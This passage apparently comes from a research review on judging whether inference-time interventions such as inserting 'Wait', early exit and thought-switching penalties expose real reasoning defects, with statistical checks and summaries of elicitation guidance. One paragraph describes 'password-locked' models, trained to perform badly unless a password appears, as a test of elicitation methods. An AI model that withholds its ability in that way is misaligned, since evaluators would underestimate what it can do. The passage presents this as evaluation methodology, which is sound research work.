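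Knowing the right length in advance helped only a little on another kind of hard problem. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models puzzles that required rearranging a list by swapping neighbouring items. The models solved 17% to 42% of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps. Telling them the minimum number of swaps raised their scores by 3.6 to 6.9 points, though part of that gain may have come from the number being a clue to the solution. With access to a search program, the models solved 76% to 94%. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models losing track of the list as the steps accumulated, which a better stopping point would not fix.

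## When an accuracy gain points to a quality defect

An accuracy gain is evidence of a quality defect only if simpler explanations don't account for it. The usual ones are an unfinished or badly scored baseline, chance, extra computation, and settings chosen using the test results. Most published gains could be explained by at least one of these.

### An unfinished or badly scored baseline

DEER's accuracy gain for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA Diamond does not point to a quality defect, because many of the extra correct answers probably replaced responses that had no answer.

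Researchers can easily check for this by counting the baseline responses that hit the token limit, forcing an answer from each one, and seeing how much of the gain remains. The check is necessary even when the limit is generous. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 44% of the chains, and a limit of 16,384 still cut off 11%.

An accuracy gain can also depend on how answers are scored. Much of the apparent gain on GSM8K from the learned replacement for "Wait" disappeared under a second grading method that could extract answers given in the wrong format. Bad formatting is a real failure that the model can avoid without retraining, but it isn't a reasoning error.

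### Ten answers corrected and four broken

Suppose a model answers 100 questions once without an intervention and once with it, and its score rises from 60 to 66. (The example is invented.) The net gain of six hides changes in both directions:

| | Right with the intervention | Wrong with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 56 | 4 |
| Wrong without it | 10 | 30 |

An exact paired test uses only the 14 questions whose result changed, because the 86 with the same result both times don't help to separate the two conditions. If the intervention had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least ten improvements among the 14 would be 1,471/16,384, or about 9%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.18, so a gain this large would not be unusual even if the intervention did nothing.

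The same net gain can be stronger evidence if fewer answers change. If an intervention corrects seven answers and makes one correct answer wrong, the p-value is 0.07. If it corrects six and makes none wrong, the p-value is 0.03. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when a paper reports only the accuracy with and without the intervention.

### What further samples would settle

With random sampling, some of a model's answers change between runs without any intervention. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each of 28 questions and always got the same result on the rest, two ordinary runs would disagree on 14 questions on average, as many as in the example.

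Sampling sixteen answers per question in each condition would remove most of this noise. With those 28 uncertain questions, the standard error of the difference would fall from 3.7 points to 0.9, and a real gain of six points would stand out. But only a larger set of questions can show whether the gain would carry over to new ones. If 200 questions produced 20 corrections and eight losses, the same proportions as before, the p-value would be about 0.04.

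Repeated samples can also show what kind of correction each one was. Here are four possible results for questions that went from wrong to right:

| Question | Correct without the intervention | Correct with it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | The first change was luck |
| B | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 | The correct answer was mostly luck |
| C | 2 of 16 | 13 of 16 | A quality defect, if the token budgets are similar |
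| D | 0 of 16 | 12 of 16 | A quality defect that ordinary sampling would rarely reveal |

The samples have to be new. Researchers would have chosen these questions because the first pair of answers went from wrong to right, so counting that pair again would bias the comparison towards the intervention.

### Gains with fewer tokens and gains with more

If an intervention raises accuracy while using fewer tokens, the gain can't come from extra computation. Early exit and bans on reflection words are therefore especially informative when they raise accuracy, although their reliable benefits have mostly been shorter reasoning. When an intervention raises accuracy but uses more tokens, the gain could come from better use of the thinking or just from more of it.

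This argument requires a token count that covers all the computation a method uses. In one retest, DEER used more tokens than ordinary thinking because of its trial answers, even though its final responses were shorter. When Muennighoff and colleagues combined s1-32B with REBASE, a search method in which a second model scores partial solutions, their reported token counts left out the second model's computation. Even when a full count shows a saving, the baseline's accuracy may be understated, because its longer responses are more likely to be cut off by a length limit.

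A gain with more tokens can still be informative if the experiment has a control that uses the same number of tokens differently. The s1 experiments had something close to such a control. When the software blocked the end-of-thinking marker without appending any word, the extra thinking didn't raise accuracy on any of the three tests.

### Asking again instead

The most general control is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. If an intervention triples the length of a response, it should at least beat a vote among three ordinary responses.

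By this standard, the thought-switching penalty did well on QwQ-32B-Preview, where a single answer with the penalty slightly beat a vote among four ordinary answers on AIME 2024. For DeepSeek-R1, however, Wang and colleagues report 74.8% for a single answer with the penalty and 79.3% for a vote among four ordinary answers. R1 could evidently solve more of these problems than its average answer suggested, but the penalty recovered little of that ability. Repeatedly adding "Wait" did much worse than voting at the same budget.

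Voting can also be a weak baseline. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes only makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) suggests that this matters more when models reason before answering. On GPQA Diamond, agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones less well with reasoning on than with it off, at both model sizes tested (8 and 32 billion parameters). Because voting works less well on such a test, an intervention's margin over it may overstate the intervention's benefit.

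### Settings chosen without the test answers

Wang and colleagues tuned their penalty using problems from earlier years, whereas SmartSwitch probably chose its threshold by trying several on the test itself and keeping the best.

Picking the best of several settings can produce a large apparent gain even when none of them helps. The 7-billion-parameter R1 model's scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. If researchers tried five useless settings, ran each once and reported the best score, that score would on average be about 7 points above the model's true one. That is more than the gain from TIP or from adding "Wait" to s1-32B.

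NoWait has a milder form of the same problem. It drew its list of banned words from a model's responses to AIME 2025, which was also one of its tests. It used only the questions and not the answers, so this is less worrying than a tuned threshold, but drawing the list from other questions would have avoided the overlap.

### Whether the corrected errors fit the defect

An intervention can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. The statistical evidence on AIME is strongest for TIP among the four families, but the results fit TIP's own explanation poorly because the model that gained the most accuracy was the one whose switching fell least.

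A direct test would compare the wrong and corrected responses to each problem. If underthinking caused the original error, the wrong response should contain an approach that the model dropped, and the corrected response should carry that approach through to the answer. If the corrected response uses a different approach, the penalty may have helped in some other way. The person or model comparing the responses shouldn't know which condition each came from.

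It also helps to apply a disturbance that should not fix the defect, as Yu and colleagues did when they banned unrelated words.

### What pass@k adds

If the unmodified model sometimes solves a question, it is capable of solving it. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) argues for pass@k on this basis, as a test of whether any response the model might produce contains a correct line of reasoning. An intervention that raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged has probably made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve. If pass@k also rises, as it did for QwQ-32B-Preview with TIP, the intervention has produced answers that ordinary sampling seldom finds. That can also be evidence of a quality defect, because the definition concerns what the weights can do rather than what the model usually outputs.

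This reasoning is less reliable when a question has few possible answers, because guessing can produce the right one. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 1 − 0.75¹⁶ = 99% of the time. QwQ-32B-Preview's pass@16 on GPQA Diamond was 90.3%, lower than random guessing would achieve, so neither that score nor its rise to 91.2% with the penalty is strong evidence. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason.

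This can also happen when answers aren't multiple-choice. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. An ordinary Qwen model solved every problem at least once when given 8,192 attempts at each. As they point out, pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows if the model has any chance of producing each correct answer.

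They propose asking how reliably a model solves each question. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of questions on which at least a fraction τ of the model's answers are correct. If G(τ) is that share, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

so pass@k is a weighted average of coverage at every level of reliability. The weights lean heavily towards low levels as k grows. At k = 16, half of the total weight falls on success rates below about 4%.

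The same Qwen model, tested on five kinds of mathematics problem, solved 14.9% of the questions at least a fifth of the time but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. An intervention would have the best chance of making an unreliable ability reliable on the questions in between, which make up nearly 14% of the test. The model's average accuracy of 8.3% doesn't show how many of these questions there are.

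Pass@k also needs its own error bars. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports three evaluations of one small Qwen3 model on AIME 2026 that differed only in random seed. With eight answers per problem, pass@8 was 53.3%, 56.7% and 66.7%, and the run with the highest pass@8 had the lowest average accuracy. Wang and colleagues estimated pass@16 from 32 answers, which reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

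### Guidance on elicitation

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities face a similar question. They want to know what a model could do with a reasonable amount of help, and they call finding this out elicitation. METR (2024), a research group that runs such tests, divided failures into three kinds in its March guidelines. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task, real failures have no obvious fix, and tradeoffs have an easy fix for a particular kind of task that might cause problems on another.

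Several of METR's examples correspond closely to the failures that interventions on thinking try to correct:

| Failure | METR's category | Related intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Submits an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left | Spurious | Adding "Wait" |
| Gives up on an approach too easily | Tradeoff | Thought-switching penalty |
| Checks each step so carefully that the tokens run out | Tradeoff | Early exit or a forced answer |
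| An incorrect token limit stops the run | Spurious (a bug) | A higher limit |

METR also lists pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long as a tradeoff. This is the opposite of underthinking, and a penalty strong enough to correct underthinking could easily cause a model to persist too long.

Under METR's procedure, evaluators develop fixes on one set of tasks and then move to a separate test set. There they may correct spurious failures, by repairing the run or counting it as a success, but they leave real failures alone. For tradeoffs, they can choose in advance to correct them at test time or to stop after a reasonable effort on the development tasks.

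This suits a safety test, where missing a dangerous ability is the worse mistake. It is too lenient for deciding whether an intervention works, because evaluators look for reasons to discount a result only when the model fails. A model that solves each task half the time would score 75% if evaluators reran each failure once. METR's *autonomy evals guide* says the process can overestimate ability if evaluators treat real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss fixable ones. METR also describes the categories as reasoned guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

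One check METR suggests, testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, would be useful for interventions on thinking. Researchers train such a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, so they know it has an ability that its usual output doesn't show. If an intervention failed to recover that ability, its failure on an ordinary model would be weaker evidence that the ordinary model lacks the ability being tested.

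Later guidance puts more emphasis on experimental design. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute asks researchers to set an appropriate baseline, run a pilot, keep test data out of development, fix egregious failures and report negative results. The institute says elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. NAAIMES (2026), a document from an international network of evaluation bodies, places elicitation experiments at the design stage of an evaluation, before coding and the main run.

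None of this is a settled standard. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the American standards agency NIST kept open for comments until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. NIST has also tried generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) on results from 22 frontier models on three tests, including GPQA Diamond. In many cases, the GLMMs measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

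### Why a failed intervention proves little

A failed intervention is weak evidence of a capability limit because it tests only one way of generating text from the same weights. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post on UK AISI's work, notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model "can be engineered to solve more tasks".

If accuracy doesn't change, the intervention may not have taken effect, as when QwQ-32B kept reasoning after the software closed its thinking phase. An intervention can also correct as many answers as it makes wrong, which leaves the average unchanged even though there is a defect on some of the questions.

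Small experiments also often miss real effects. In the invented example, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least 12 of the 14 changed answers are corrections. If each change had a 10 in 14 chance of being a correction, the intervention would work, but only 19% of such experiments would show a significant gain.

Repeated failure under ordinary sampling is somewhat better evidence, but the number of attempts matters. If a model fails a question 16 times out of 16, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%. After 64 failures out of 64, that upper limit falls to about 5%. Even then, the samples test only one way of generating text. A strong case for a capability limit would need either failures under several very different methods, with enough tokens to finish, or a theoretical argument such as the one about facts a model never learned.

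### Ability activated, or ability learned

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples were enough to make a reasoning model because pretraining had exposed the original Qwen model to so much reasoning that the ability was already there. The short extra training "just activates it", and budget forcing extends it further. On this view, a gain from "Wait" is expected, because the model's usual output doesn't use all of its ability.

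Wu sees a "fundamental difference" between forcing a model to think longer and training it to do so. He says only training reliably raises a model's performance above its earlier best.

The s1 paper's comparisons of training data give some support to each side. Training on all 59,000 available examples instead of 1,000 raised AIME accuracy only from 50.0% to 53.3%, well within the noise, as you would expect if the first thousand had activated most of the existing ability. But the choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training on a thousand examples chosen only for variety of subject left the score at 26.7%, the same as before any training, which is odd if a little training is enough to activate the ability. A model from the same family that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%, so far more training, or better examples, can add a great deal beyond activation.

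The two accounts mostly concern different things, and both could be right. Training may draw heavily on abilities a model already has, while forcing the trained model to continue adds little. Wu has the better evidence on budget forcing, since adding "Wait" did not change his R1-distilled model's average accuracy on AIME. The best counterexample is the small Llama model whose GSM8K score rose sharply with one new embedding. GSM8K problems are much easier than AIME problems, which fits the idea that forced continuation helps a model with mistakes it can already recognise.

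### From open weights to closed frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, many of which are small or date from late 2024 and early 2025. Outsiders generally can't edit the thinking of closed frontier models, though they can often set an effort level or a thinking budget. The effect of these settings also depends on how the developer trained the model to respond to them, so changing them is a different experiment from inserting "Wait".

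Among the open models, the gains tend to shrink as the models improve. TIP removed about 9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's errors on AIME 2024, 7% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's and 4% of R1's, although the last two figures could be noise. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 1.9% of chains from the newest model, Qwen3.5-2B, reached a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one, compared with 3.4% for the much older R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Both results are weak evidence that better training removes some of these defects, but they cover too few models to support predictions about the largest systems.

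Evidence from closed models is sparse. In the TRACE study, both DEER and TRACE lowered average accuracy on Gemini 2.5 Flash, as they did on the open models. UK AISI warns that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so success or failure on open models is weak evidence about a particular closed model.

Anyone who can sample a closed model repeatedly can run some of the tests without editing its thinking. They can compare the average accuracy of its individual answers with the accuracy of a majority vote, or measure how reliably it solves each question on a test with open-ended answers. A large gap between what the model sometimes solves and what it usually solves would point to unused ability. Finding out whether premature switching, needless checking or something else is responsible would take access that, for now, mostly only the developers have.
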